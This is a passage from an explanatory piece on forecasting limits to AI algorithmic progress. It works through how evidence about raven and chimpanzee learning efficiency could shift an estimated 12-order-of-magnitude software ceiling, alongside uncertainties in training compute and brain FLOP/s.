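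The estimated rate of improvement can also depend on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same efficient variant. Compared with an LSTM, they appear to improve by 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow. They show no improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because their advantage stays at twofold.

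A slowdown in software progress would not show where the ceiling is either. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team that found the most important past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, progress could stall when companies run short of chips, even if software is still far below its own limit. Davidson and Houlden assume in their model that returns to research decline steadily as software nears the ceiling, but they say that returns could also drop sharply much earlier or stay steady until the last order of magnitude before the ceiling.

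### How far a bird result could move the estimate

Bird brains could affect the 12-order estimate mainly through the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude that separate human learning from the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden already include a factor of 3 to 30 for a better learning algorithm, with a midpoint of about 9.5. Suppose researchers measured the operations in a raven's brain and found that its algorithm is 13 times as efficient as a chimpanzee's, and a similar improvement were possible in humans. Replacing the midpoint with 13 would add only 0.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.1 if the estimate didn't already include such a factor. Replacing it with 40, the largest gain that the raven's energy use suggests, would add 0.6.

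A more generous calculation also includes ravens' fast learning. Suppose a chimpanzee needed four years, a figure invented for illustration, to reach the scores that a raven reaches in four months. The raven would then gain another factor of 12. Combined with a 40-fold better algorithm, and with no allowance for overlap, this would add 2.7 orders of magnitude. The total would rise from 12 to 14.7, still within the original range of 9 to 15.

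Ravens might instead turn out to get no more from each operation than apes do. This wouldn't show that no better learning algorithm exists, since birds and apes share the same kinds of neurons. Even if we concluded that none exists and removed the factor of 3 to 30, the total would fall by only about one order of magnitude, to 11.

Other uncertainties are larger. Replacing the assumed training run of 10²⁹ FLOP with the 10²⁷ estimated for 2026 models lowers the total by two orders of magnitude. Using 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the human brain, the ends of Carlsmith's main range, moves it by two orders in either direction. Also, if the algorithms that work well in large systems differ from those that work well in small ones, a raven's efficiency may tell us little about a model trained with millions of times as much compute.

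The low energy use of bird neurons would not change the software estimate, because it is a hardware gain. Davidson and colleagues separately estimate that chips could improve by about 6 orders of magnitude before reaching Landauer's limit. The threefold energy saving in bird neurons is about half an order of magnitude.
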